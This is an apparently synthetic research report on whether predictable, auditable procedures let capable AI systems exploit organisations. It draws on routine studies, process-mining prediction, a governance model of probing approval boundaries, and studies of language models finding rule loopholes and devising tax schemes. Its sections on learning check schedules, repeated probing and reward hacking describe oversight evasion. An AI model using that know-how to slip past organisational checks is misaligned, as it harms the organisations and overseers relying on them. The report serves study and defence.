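# Whether predictable procedures help capable AI systems exploit organisations

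## The argument and its terms

Organisations write down procedures partly so that a second person can check the work. A bank, for example, has rules about who may approve a loan and keeps records of who did. Anyone who wants to get past the check can study the same rules. Economists and security researchers know this problem well from human adversaries, such as firms that cheat on inspections. How much a predictable procedure helps a capable AI system exploit an organisation is a newer question, and most of the field evidence still concerns people and firms.

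### A review every Friday

A *routine* is a repeated, recognisable pattern of interdependent actions that several people or systems carry out. For example, an office might review the week's payments above €10,000 every Friday. One clerk lists them, a second compares each invoice with the purchase order, and a manager signs the result. The *procedure* is the written or official version of the routine, in this case the one in the office manual, and practice may not match it. The manual may require the manager to read every invoice, but in the last week of each quarter she signs them all unread.

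The review is *legible* because an outsider with the manual can see what happens, in what order and who does it. It is *auditable* because the signed lists stay on file, so a third party can check afterwards whether the office followed its procedure. It is *predictable* because an observer can say in advance what the office will do, when and where. A supplier who knows the manual knows on Monday that nobody will check a payment of exactly €10,000, and that a payment of €12,000 sent on Friday evening will go unchecked for a week.

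A *strategic adversary* is an agent that forms expectations about its overseers and chooses its actions accordingly. A supplier who splits a €1 million bill into a hundred payments of €10,000 is one, unlike a clerk who mistypes an amount. For the argument in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), an AI system counts as a strategic adversary if it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, whether or not it has desires, consciousness or true understanding.

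The *attack surface* is all the points at which an adversary can act on a system or an organisation. Engineers mostly use the term for code and networks. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) extends it to the evidence people rely on, the authority they delegate and what they can understand in time to step in. One weak point it lists is the difference between a recorded approval and a meaningful human judgment. For example, when the manager signs without reading, the file is complete even though the last check never took place.

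### Four things an adversary may know

"Knowing the procedure" can mean several things, and an adversary may have one kind of knowledge without the others:

- The rule: the office reviews payments above €10,000.
- The timing of the checks: it does so on Fridays.
- What the checks miss: the second clerk compares the invoice with the order, but never checks that the supplier exists.
- How particular people respond: she queries every consultancy fee, while the colleague who covers for her in August passes anything with a director's initials on it.

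The manual reveals the rule and the day. A careful reader may infer some of the blind spots. Someone has to watch the office or send it test cases to find out about August.

Timing is the easiest of these to hide, but hiding it has drawbacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside reviews of the companies that build the most advanced models, argues that unannounced visits let evaluators be more confident that they are seeing normal conditions and not ones the developer has prepared. However, the developer then has to arrange vetting, supervision and system access at short notice, and may have to pause a large training run. Surprise also adds little where the thing under assessment would be hard to change before a visit, even for someone who knew the date.

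Sometimes knowing the measure is enough to game it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites earlier work on fairness metrics, which score how evenly a model treats different groups. Providers can game these metrics when they can anticipate how the evaluation will go.

A procedure can be legible without being predictable. Suppose the office drops its threshold, draws ten payments of any size by lot each week, and publishes this rule in its manual. An auditor can confirm that the office drew ten, but the supplier can read the rule and still not know whether his payment is among them. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates the same contrast over twelve rounds. One auditor checks in four evenly spaced rounds, and another in four rounds picked by a pseudo-random generator. A cheat who knows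 the fixed calendar has eight safe rounds, while one who knows only the random rule starts with a one-in-three chance of a check in each round. But once he has counted four checks, he knows that the remaining rounds will not be checked, and if he learns the generator's starting number, he can reproduce the whole schedule.

### The premises

The argument that predictable procedures help AI systems exploit organisations has four premises:

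1. Oversight that a third party can audit needs standard, recorded steps.
2. Such steps let an observer predict what the organisation will do.
3. A capable AI system can build that prediction cheaply.
4. A strategic system gains by acting where the checks are not.

The conclusion is that measures that make oversight auditable also make it exploitable.

An organisation cannot easily escape the argument by giving up premise 1. The EU's AI Act and related laws increasingly require outside assessments of high-risk AI systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that companies may be unable to meet basic compliance and oversight duties if they deploy AI agents that develop compressed signals and shorthand among themselves that the companies cannot read. Premise 1 does not specify how much has to be standard. The office with the lottery follows fixed steps to hold the draw,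 but those steps do not determine the result. The later sections on airport patrols, nuclear inspections and government audits describe real institutions that work this way. They commit in advance to what game theorists call mixed strategies, which set the probability of each action and leave the action itself to chance.

Whether standard steps make an organisation predictable (premise 2) is a factual question about how regular work is in practice, and the research on routines in the next section addresses it directly. The evidence on whether AI can make predictions with little effort (premise 3) comes from models that search written rules for loopholes, an agent's attempt to get malicious code into a software project, and models that recognise a standard test. The best field evidence that adversaries move to where there are no checks (premise 4) is about people, namely the makers of diesel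 cars, polluters near air monitors that run on a published calendar, and fish sellers in Chile.

A gap in the checks is worth exploiting only if the gain outweighs the effort and the risk of being caught. The supplier who splits his bill to stay under the threshold must send a hundred invoices, and anyone who later reads the file is likely to notice the identical amounts. *Displacement* means moving a violation to a time, place or form that nobody checks, instead of giving it up. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can redesign its violation after a regulator detects it. If AI lowers the cost of the redesign, the regulator's deterrence threshold rises, so monitoring that used to be enough may no longer deter. In the same model, a half-hearted investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, especially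 when there are too few people to review what the AI flags.

### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument with an AI system as the adversary, though two authors come close. The version above combines pieces from separate literatures.

In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that AI systems would find loopholes in tax codes, financial rules and other social systems, and would exploit them faster than institutions designed to deal with human cheats could respond. This prediction is an early form of premises 3 and 4. Schneier added that before an AI system can start such a search, someone has to formalise the rules so that a computer can use them, set a goal and supply feedback. He therefore counted the ambiguity of most human systems as a "near-term security defense".

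That defence looks weaker now that language models can work from rules in ordinary prose. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests them on 72 simulated rule systems, some of which the researchers rebuilt from historical rules after removing the later patches. The feedback part of Schneier's condition holds up better. Audit procedures tend to satisfy it, because a review that passes or flags each case gives a system a signal it can learn from. Schneier expected defenders to win in the long run, since they can search a new rule for loopholes before it takes effect. He worried about the years before then, and in a piece for the Belfer Center he described newly capable AIs "turned loose on our legacy rules".

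The closest match to the full argument is a formal model of government in Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026). In the model, a state builds AI into its administration and adds standard reviews so that courts and auditors can check the decisions. The government then loses power to a successor who wants to abuse the system. The reviews either pass or flag every proposed action. Officials who submit a draft, watch the result and revise can learn where the boundary between the two lies, and can then do damage in ways that pass. Peterson calls this boundary the "alignment surface", where alignment means agreement with law and procedure, not AI alignment in the usual sense.

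Underneath is a simple search. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a single draft passes review and has real potential for harm, and $\psi$ the chance that it then survives challenge for long enough to matter. With $M$ drafts at each of $N$ independent decision points, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-\rho\psi)^{MN}$$

As an illustration, if $\rho\psi$ is 1%, fifty drafts at a single decision point give a chance of just under 40%, and fifty drafts at each of ten points give more than 99%. Standardisation affects $\rho$ because stable criteria make each rejection more informative for the next draft. Peterson assumes this effect without measuring it, so the model is not evidence that the effect is large.

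What the model does offer is a way to weigh the harm of standard procedures against their benefit. Total failure, in Peterson's notation, is

$$F = 1-(1-F_0)\,e^{-(\mu_0+\eta x s)}$$

Here $F_0$ is the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds, $x$ is how much of the administration runs through the AI-assisted process, and $s$ is how far that process is codified. The quiet abuse that would be possible anyway is $\mu_0$, and $\eta$ is how strongly scale and codification add to it. More codification lowers $F_0` because departures from procedure become easier to spot, but each round lowers it by less. Codification also raises the added quiet abuse, $\eta x s$. Early rounds can therefore make the state safer and later rounds can make it more fragile. The turning point comes when the added quiet abuse begins to outweigh the remaining gain against open abuse.

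Peterson's division of codification into two parts creates a problem for the conclusion of the four-premise argument. Better records for overseers only ever lower the risk, while a more stable approval boundary only ever raises it. The two look like one thing because common reforms deliver them together. If an organisation could keep the records and make the boundary less stable, it would have auditable oversight without the extra exposure, and the conclusion would be false for it. Peterson also considers the objection that clearer rules shrink the grey zone in which abuse goes unnoticed. If they shrink it fast enough, the turning point disappears.

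Peterson's adversary is a human government, and the AI is on the reviewers' side. When the adversary is an AI system, $M$ matters most, because an official may give up after a handful of drafts while an AI system can produce thousands. That capacity is most of what "cheaply" means in premise 3. Overseers also have some control over $M$. Peterson's safeguards include limits on how many variants anyone may submit, a separation between those who review a policy and those who implement it, and faster ways to reverse policies that should not have passed.

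### Strangers and residents

The idea of legibility owes much to the political scientist James Scott. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how states introduced surnames, standard measures and land registers to make people and territory readable from the centre, "and hence manipulable". He contrasts Bruges around 1500, whose lanes confused anyone who hadn't grown up there, with the grid of Chicago, where a policeman from elsewhere can find any address. His test is whether an outsider needs a local guide, because that need gives a place at least some insulation from outside control. People also adapt to a measure once they know it. In an essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott recalls the French tax on doors and windows, which assessors counted from the street as a stand-in for the size of a house. Peasants responded by building and renovating with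 as few openings as possible, and rural health suffered for more than a century. This report applies Scott's idea about states and their subjects to an adversary studying an organisation, who can use its manual as a local guide.

An organisation's procedures may confuse outsiders but not insiders, so it matters whether the AI system is inside or outside the organisation. Someone outside may use an AI system as a tool. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives an extreme example, in which a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI uses it to look for legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. In such cases the people supply the aim, so premise 4 requires only that the AI be competent.

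An AI system that prepares the Friday payments is more like a resident. It can see past lists, past rejections and who was on duty in August, so over time it may learn all four kinds of knowledge without a leak. Premise 4 is a much stronger claim for such a system, because it requires the system itself to act as if it had an aim that its overseers would block. The organisation also decides what the system may see and how often it may try, and can review its logs.

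An outside attacker doesn't face those limits, but each probe risks exposure, and most of what an outsider can read is the written procedure rather than the routine staff actually follow. The more closely the office follows its own manual, the less this hinders the attacker.

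## How predictable organisational routines are

Field studies since the 1990s have undermined management scholars' long-held assumption that staff follow the manual fairly closely. However, some of these studies used the logs of office software, and a simple program can predict much of what happens next from such logs.

### Why organisations have routines

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon explained routines as a result of scarce attention. Nobody can think through every case afresh, so organisations learn what March and Simon called performance programs. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) describes a performance program as a fixed response to a defined stimulus, learned over time, that saves people from having to search for a solution. In the payments office of the previous section, an invoice above €10,000 is the stimulus and the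 Friday review is the response. A supplier who knows the program can choose whether to trigger the review.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter defined routines as "regular and predictable behavior patterns of firms". They saw routines partly as memory, because an organisation keeps much of its knowledge by repeating the work. A clerk may know how to pay a Norwegian supplier only because she does it every month. They also saw routines as truces between people with different interests. Suppose the purchasing department wants to pay suppliers at once, while the accountants want to check every invoice. The €10,000 threshold is then a compromise between the two departments. Changing it would reopen the dispute, which may be one reason why known weak points stay in place.

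Managers also standardise work to control it. Frederick Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) provided a basis for using routines this way, since a manager who has prescribed the best way to do a task can check whether workers follow it. Routines also help people coordinate their work. Becker and Zirpoli (2008), in *Applying organizational routines in analyzing the behavior of organizations*, start from the view that every organisation has to coordinate tasks that depend on one another, and they expect routines to help. For example, the second clerk in the payments office can compare invoices with orders only if the first clerk's list arrives when she expects it. However, Becker (2004), in *Organizational routines*, reviewed two decades of research and found that scholars disagreed about what routines are and what effects they have.

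On all of these accounts, routines are useful largely because they are predictable. If colleagues could not predict each other, they would save little attention and coordinate badly, so an organisation cannot simply get rid of predictability. But colleagues often need to predict less than an attacker wants to know. The second clerk, for example, needs to know that a list of payments will come on Friday, and can do her work just as well even if the payments on it were picked at random.

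### The idea and the performance

Scholars who built on Nelson and Winter's work to study firms' capabilities mostly treated the routine as a black box and assumed that people carry it out as designed. Premise 2 says that standard steps let an observer predict what the organisation will do. If the observer has only the manual, the premise needs a similar assumption.

In 2003, by contrast, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished the *ostensive* aspect of a routine, the general idea people have of it, from the *performative* aspect, what particular people do at a particular time and place. People use the idea to guide their work and to account for it afterwards. They also interpret, adapt and sometimes ignore the idea, and over time what they do changes it. The manager who signs payments without reading them at the end of the quarter would still say that she had reviewed them. If she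 does this every week for a year, her successor may learn that reviewing payments only means signing them.

Earlier fieldwork had produced similar findings. Pentland and Rueter found in 1994 that people varied more in how they performed routines than previous research had acknowledged. Feldman found in 2000 that routines, which most scholars regarded as a source of inertia, could themselves bring about change.

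This gap between idea and performance makes a routine hard to learn from outside. Becker and Zirpoli studied how engineers at a European car-design centre with about 750 employees check that parts fit together, for example that an engine fits under the bonnet. They went through about 2,000 pages of official norms and procedures. To find out how the engineers actually worked together, they also needed more than 60 hours of interviews, and one researcher spent ten months at the centre, attending meetings and helping with tasks. An AI system can read 2,000 pages in minutes, but it can't learn what the researcher saw in those ten months as quickly unless it already works there or someone has recorded what the engineers do.

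### Invoices in four organisations

*The (N)Ever-Changing World* (Pentland, Haerem and Hillison, 2011) uses data on invoice processing from four organisations. Invoice processing should be a favourable case for the older view, because accounting standards and internal controls push firms to handle invoices uniformly. If that view is right, each organisation should show a few patterns of action that stay the same, and unusual patterns should come mainly from unusual invoices.

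The researchers found hundreds of distinct patterns, which changed significantly within five months without any visible outside cause. The changes did not look like learning or better performance. Large invoices from unusual vendors did not explain the atypical patterns, but the experience of the people involved helped to explain them. This puts a cheat at a disadvantage if they have learned the rule and the timing but not how particular people respond.

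Hillison's dissertation, *Digitally-Enabled Organizational Routines at the Organization-Environment Boundary* (2009), shows in more detail how such a measurement works. He analysed one construction company in Norway, whose workflow software logged every action on every invoice. He drew 2,000 invoices at random from the log for June 2005 to May 2006. Each had an entry phase, in which a clerk or the software recorded details such as the date and the amount, and most then went through one or more approvals, 2,852 in all.

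The software's designers had drawn the process as a flowchart with a few boxes for scanning, registration, authorisation and posting. In the log, entry was nearly that simple, taking 9 to 20 actions per invoice and about 10 on average. Approval varied much more, taking 2 to 45 actions. The three approvals Hillison prints as examples all begin with someone or something entering the accounting period and then the currency, but they then diverge and end after 16, 18 and 21 actions.

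To measure whether the routine was stable, Hillison treated it as a Markov process, in which the chance of the next action depends only on the current one. The estimate is a matter of counting:

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{n_{ab}}{n_a}$$

Here $n_{ab}$ is the number of times action $b$ came directly after action $a$, and $n_a$ is the number of times anything came after $a$. Hillison tabulated these counts separately for each half of the year and compared the two tables with a likelihood-ratio test. Chance could not explain the difference for either entry or approval. Part of the shift may be seasonal, since the split fell at the end of December and construction in northern Europe slows in winter. In related work, he and his co-authors found such shifts in three of four organisations.

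The dissertation and the later article disagree on whether an invoice's size affects how it is processed, which matters to a supplier who splits his bills. At the Norwegian firm, the smallest quarter of invoices, up to about 1,200 kroner, went through different patterns of action from the rest. Patterns also differed between frequent and rare vendors. Hillison got the 1,200-kroner cutoff by dividing the sample into quarters, so it need not match any rule of the firm. Still, anyone with the same log could have found, without seeing the manual, that small invoices were treated differently.

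The article reports that automation can increase this variety under some circumstances, although Hillison had predicted that more automation would go with less variety. Automated offices are therefore not necessarily uniform. The software studied was ordinary workflow software from the 2000s, which follows fixed rules, so we cannot infer from this result how an office staffed by language models would behave.

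These findings are also compatible with the invoices being predictable. A sample of 2,000 invoices contains many thousands of transitions, enough for a test to detect shifts too small to be of much use to a defender. Whole sequences can also vary a great deal while single steps remain easy to guess. Suppose an observer can name the next step correctly 85% of the time, and that his errors are independent. His chance of getting every step right in a twenty-step case is $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%. Such a process would produce many different patterns, but the observer would still predict most steps correctly.

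### Predicting the next step from a log

Auditors value event logs because the system records extra data automatically and independently of the person being audited, as Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi explain in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*. A manager can sign invoices without reading them, but she can't easily hide that she signed forty in two minutes. The same property makes the log valuable to an adversary, because it shows how staff actually perform the routine rather than how the manual describes it.

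Researchers in process mining, the field that reconstructs work from such logs, have a standard test of how predictable the steps in a log are. They give a model the first part of a case, such as a loan application, and check whether it predicts the next step. Fertig, Kirchdorfer and Sesterhenn (2026), in *Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models*, ran this test on five public logs of expense claims and loan applications. They compared small neural networks trained only on the log with two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned on the same log. The table gives the share of steps each model predicted correctly.

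| Log | Always guessing the most common step | Best network trained only on the log | The two language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid travel costs | 12% | 78% | 62% and 68% |
| Requests for payment | 17% | 89% | 88% and 88% |
| Travel permits | 8% | 73% | 64% and 70% |
| Loan applications, 2012 | 23% | 78% | 48% and 64% |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 15% | 86% | 80% and 81% |

The models were trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, so the figures already reflect any drift between the two periods. A routine can therefore change over time, as Pentland's group found, without becoming hard to predict.

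Much simpler methods do almost as well. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Simple Agents*, tested a program that predicts the next action in a case by picking the one that most often followed the same four actions in the past. It was right 62% to 87% of the time on five real logs, while an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, reached 65% to 88%. Both did worst on a hospital's log of sepsis treatment, where the next step depends more on the patient's condition.

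Weytjens and Weber (2026), in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, went further and ignored everything except the current step $a_k$. Their baseline predicts

$$\hat a_{k+1}=\arg\max_a P(a\mid a_k)$$

which means the most frequent successor in the kind of table that Hillison built for the invoices. On average, the fine-tuned language models had higher accuracy than this baseline on only two of seven logs. The baseline took one or two seconds to run, and the largest language models up to 281 minutes. Small Transformers, networks with the same basic design as language models but with no previous training on text, often did better than both.

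None of these language models had more than four billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what the best AI systems could do with a log. Among the models Weytjens and Weber tested, larger ones had no consistent advantage, perhaps because some of what decides the next step is not in the log. In any case, a capable AI agent can write the counting program, which is a few lines of code, instead of predicting the steps itself.

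Without a log, a language model has to predict the next step from what the names of the steps mean. It can guess that "approve invoice" comes before "pay invoice" much as a new employee would. According to Weytjens and Weber, earlier researchers found this kind of prediction too hard for off-the-shelf language models that saw only a few examples, and got better results after fine-tuning. Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa (2025), in *LLMs that Understand Processes*, trained language models on several such tasks at once, with modest gains for next-step prediction. Their examples came from process models, which are diagrams of how work is supposed to run. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) reports that a single training pass through 1.3 million next-step examples took up to 23 hours. A language model of this kind predicts what a sensible office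 would do, roughly as someone who had read the manual could.

Whether an AI system can predict a routine with little effort (premise 3) therefore depends mostly on what it can read. With the log, prediction takes almost no effort, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could do it fairly well. With only the manual, the system will often be wrong about approvals like those at the Norwegian firm. This makes access to logs a security question. It also complicates the division in Peterson's model of government, where better records for overseers always lower the risk. That holds as long as only the overseers read the records, but an AI agent that handles payments may well read them too.

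How much someone can learn from a log also depends on the kind of work it records. Weytjens and Weber counted the partial histories in each log, meaning everything that had happened in a case up to some point. Requests for payment, the work a thief most wants to predict, were at the regular end, with the ten most common histories making up 78% of the total. In another log, with 324 different activities, 168,344 of the 201,243 partial histories were distinct, and every model performed poorly.

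### What accuracy is worth to an attacker

An accuracy of 89% is less worrying than it sounds, because most of the steps being predicted are ones nobody needs to attack. For example, correctly predicting that a clerk will enter the due date after the invoice date counts towards that figure.

The steps an attacker cares about tend to be rare. Suppose the payments office phones one supplier in fifty to confirm the bank details. A model that never predicts the call is right 98% of the time at that step, but it can't tell which suppliers will be called. Weytjens and Weber therefore also report macro-F1, a score that gives each type of activity equal weight however rare it is. On one large log with 41 activities, the models had high accuracy but a very low macro-F1, because they had learned the common steps but not the rare ones. This limits what the attacker knows, but if he stands to gain enough,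 it may be sufficient to know that only one supplier in fifty is called.

The models are also worse at predicting when something will happen. Fertig and colleagues had them estimate the time until the next event, and the best model for each log cut the squared error by only 13% to 40% compared with a naive guess. Someone who wants to time a payment for when nobody is checking gets less help from these predictions than the accuracy figures suggest, unless the checks follow a calendar.

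A log may make it nearly certain that the next action is "approve" without showing what would have made the approver refuse. The firm in Hillison's sample had paid all 2,000 invoices, so a model trained on them could predict payment perfectly but not which false invoice a clerk would catch. Hillison points out that good performance would show up only later, if the firm had paid a fraudulent invoice or failed to pay a correct one.

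An adversary's own case is also unlike most of those in the log. The benchmarks measure how well a model predicts ordinary cases, whereas a fake supplier wants to know how the office will react to something it may never have seen. In the invoice study, large invoices from unusual vendors did not generally receive atypical handling, which is somewhat encouraging for him. But he can't be sure from the log that his own case will be handled the same way, and he can only find out by sending something and risking exposure.

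High accuracy therefore supports premise 2, that standard steps make an organisation predictable, more than the conclusion that they make it exploitable. An adversary who can predict normal handling can make a false invoice look normal and notice when the office starts to treat it differently, but he still has to find out what the checks miss.

### What standardisation buys

An organisation that cut back its standard procedures to become less predictable would lose significant benefits. Some of the best measurements of these benefits come from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization recommended a 19-item checklist for operating theatres, which includes confirming the patient's identity before the first incision.

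Haynes and colleagues published the best-known test of the checklist in 2009, comparing patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced its 19 questions. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, as *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* records, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, a figure that *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study from Chile, also cites. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the hospitals at the same time, including the staff's knowledge that researchers were watching.

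The result did not hold everywhere. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before hospitals across Ontario introduced checklists with more than 100,000 afterwards, and found no significant change in deaths or complications. In Scotland, by contrast, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths, according to the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general trend in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the checklist may explain only part of the fall.

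Another review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, covers 25 studies with mixed results. Complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% at a site in the Philippines, and from 12.4% to 8.0% at one in England. A study of 426 sites in 28 European nations found no clear relationship between the pattern of checklist use and death rates in individual countries.

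Part of the explanation may be that routines differ from written procedures. A hospital can adopt the checklist on paper while its surgical teams rush through it, and the article *Surgical checklists* notes that practice has fallen short in some cases. That could explain the Ontario result, but so could a simpler explanation, that care there was already good enough to leave little room for improvement. In either case, the written procedure alone does not secure the benefit, although it is the part that auditors can most easily confirm and outsiders can most easily read.

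Surgery is also an easy setting for standardisation, because nobody in the operating theatre gains from evading the checklist. A hospital can publish all 19 items without making infections more likely. A fixed list of checks can give a payments office some of the same protection against forgetfulness, and it may help with AI agents that skip steps as well as with tired clerks. But someone posing as a supplier can also read the list and see that it doesn't require anyone to check that the supplier exists.

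## AI models that find loopholes in written rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the 2026 study of 72 simulated rule systems, tests how well AI models can find gaps in written rules. It starts from *reward hacking*, a familiar problem in AI training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

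Laws and company rules specify thresholds, exceptions and penalties but, like training rewards, only partly specify their purpose. The researchers therefore suspected that a model trained to do well under a set of rules would learn to find loopholes even if nobody told it to look for them. A loophole here is a way to comply with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

### Seventy-two rule systems

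The researchers called their collection SocioHack. For 32 historical systems, they took real rules with documented loopholes, removed the amendments that later closed the loopholes, and kept those amendments as an answer key. The rules cover subjects including share trading by company insiders, the entry of generic drugs into the US market, and the salary cap in professional basketball.

A language model wrote the 20 synthetic systems around ten common types of loophole, and people then checked and refined them. In one type, behaviour clusters just below a threshold, as with the supplier who keeps every payment at €10,000. In another, a firm perfects its paperwork for compliance audits and changes nothing else. The 20 fictional systems are the synthetic ones moved to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, where knowledge of real institutions is less useful.

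In each system, the model under training reads the rules, its own role, the points for each outcome and a list of loopholes already closed. It does not see the real amendments, the menu of actions that the simulation recognises, or the formulas that determine each action's consequences. It writes a plan in ordinary prose. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then identifies the menu actions in the plan, works out the consequences and adds up the points.

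Each round produces six plans, and the reward for a plan depends on how its points compare with those of other plans:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \eta=0\\ \eta+q & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is 0 if the plan is malformed or breaks one of the added rules, 0.5 if it is valid but does not beat the best score so far, and 1 if it does. The other term, $q$, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the plan's rank within its round. A valid plan can earn up to 1.5, or up to 2 if it sets a record. Training then makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

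After each round, Gemini 3 Flash writes a patch, which is a new rule in plain language, for every loophole that succeeded. Each patch joins the list of rules the model reads in the next round, so it gains nothing by repeating an old trick. Ten rounds produce 60 plans per system.

### What the search found

The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is free to download and small compared with the leading models of 2026. The researchers compared training the model with three search methods that involved no training. All four methods were limited to 60 plans per system. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found. It also gives precision for the historical rules, which is the share of a method's strategies that matched a real amendment.

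| Method | Historical | Precision on historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing 60 plans in one batch | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting repeatedly with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans so far | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical rules, the model found 61.25% of the loopholes that real amendments later closed when it was given training. The untrained model found 53.75% in one batch of 60 plans, so it already had much of the ability. Four other downloadable models, all smaller, found 46% to 52% after the same training.

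The researchers then tried to discourage the search by multiplying the penalties by up to twenty. This delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed the share of loopholes found. The simulation penalises bad outcomes such as a suspended account, which a good loophole avoids. Adjusting the training did not help much either. On three of the systems, the most effective setting lowered the average share found from 70% to 57%.

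The models were also poor at recognising their own loopholes. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its strategies, it flagged 37% of the loopholes on average. It did better on strategies with explicit legal or ethical wording than on those that exploited unclear procedures. Models often refused a blunt request to hack the system, but almost never refused when asked to earn as many points as possible. An organisation makes a similarly harmless-looking request when it gives an AI agent a target, such as minimising travel costs.

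Patching loopholes did not quickly stop the model from finding new ones. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical systems, the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Many patches banned the wording of a trick but left the incentive behind it in place, so later plans did much the same thing in more compliant language. The researchers conclude that loopholes and patches keep evolving together without reaching a stable state. There is some room for doubt, because in the hundredth round no plan passed in four of the five systems. A long enough list of patches may at least make new loopholes rare.

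### An airline ticket

One historical system rewards a traveller for reaching a destination at the lowest fare. The airline can suspend frequent-flyer accounts or confiscate miles if the traveller breaks its conditions. Ten later amendments serve as the answer key, and most of them are aimed at travellers who buy a ticket with several flights and deliberately skip some.

The trained model wrote a short plan that combined this well-known trick with advice on when to book, what luggage to bring and how to avoid drawing attention. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments. Part of it concerned what the airline's checks would miss, so a model that reads only the rules can guess at some gaps in their enforcement as well as in their wording.

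In the same example, one of the nine matches came from a suggestion to compare total costs, including fuel surcharges, which any careful traveller might do. A plan that mentions many things has many chances to match, and the researchers acknowledge that their judge may give too much credit to broad strategies.

### Memory, and models that grade models

The researchers collected the historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, many of which were probably in the model's training data. In the system based on drug patents, the first patches followed the order of real reforms, from a 2003 statute to a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has yet to pass. A model trained on text about these reforms and pending bills could produce the same sequence from memory, though the researchers interpret it as the search retracing past reforms and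 then anticipating new ones.

The fictional systems, such as a magical academy, are a better test because nobody has published their loopholes. The trained model still found 52.10% of them, so memory of particular cases can't be the whole explanation. But plain repeated sampling found 60.60%, so the advantage of training disappeared in the systems that best rule out memory. These loopholes were also easier in one sense, because each system contained a planted flaw of a familiar type and people had checked that a model could find it.

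A further experiment supports the idea that training teaches something general. A model trained only on the historical rules beat models trained directly on the synthetic or fictional ones by more than 15 points, which also put it ahead of plain sampling. However, that margin is for the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates it.

Language models also did most of the measuring. Gemini 3 Flash scored the plans, wrote the patches and judged which strategies matched which amendments, so a flaw in that model could affect all three steps. In the researchers' checks, Gemini agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs of strategies and amendments, although two people labelling the same pairs agreed with each other on only 83. Both human reviewers accepted Gemini's interpretation of what each plan involved for 81% of the plans sampled.

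A model might also have learned what scores well in the simulator instead of how to find real loopholes. To test this, the researchers asked the model which of two plans would score higher, and it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since training can instil a habit that a model can't report. The researchers didn't test any plan on a real airline, regulator or court, so the percentages measure agreement with an answer key, not whether the plans would make money.

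### Tax schemes

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used actual US tax law and had an expert grade the schemes that models wrote. They assembled 36 known tax-avoidance schemes, mostly from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Each took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct, because the public descriptions leave out details needed to carry out the scheme. According to the researchers, the IRS doesn't want to show unscrupulous taxpayers how to do it.

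When the researchers removed one step from a scheme, the best model supplied the right step slightly more than half the time. Given only the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully workable scheme in 11 of 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. The models had almost certainly seen the public descriptions of the schemes in training, so the researchers infer from these scores that details missing from the descriptions limited what the models could memorise. An authority can apparently announce that it objects to a scheme without making the scheme easy to copy.

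One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund to steer the losing half of a paired bet to one taxpayer and most of the winning half to others. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), by the same three authors, calls the scheme "probably a loser in court", but also a warning. A scheme that a court would reject can still be worth trying, because many taxpayers who use one hope they won't be audited.

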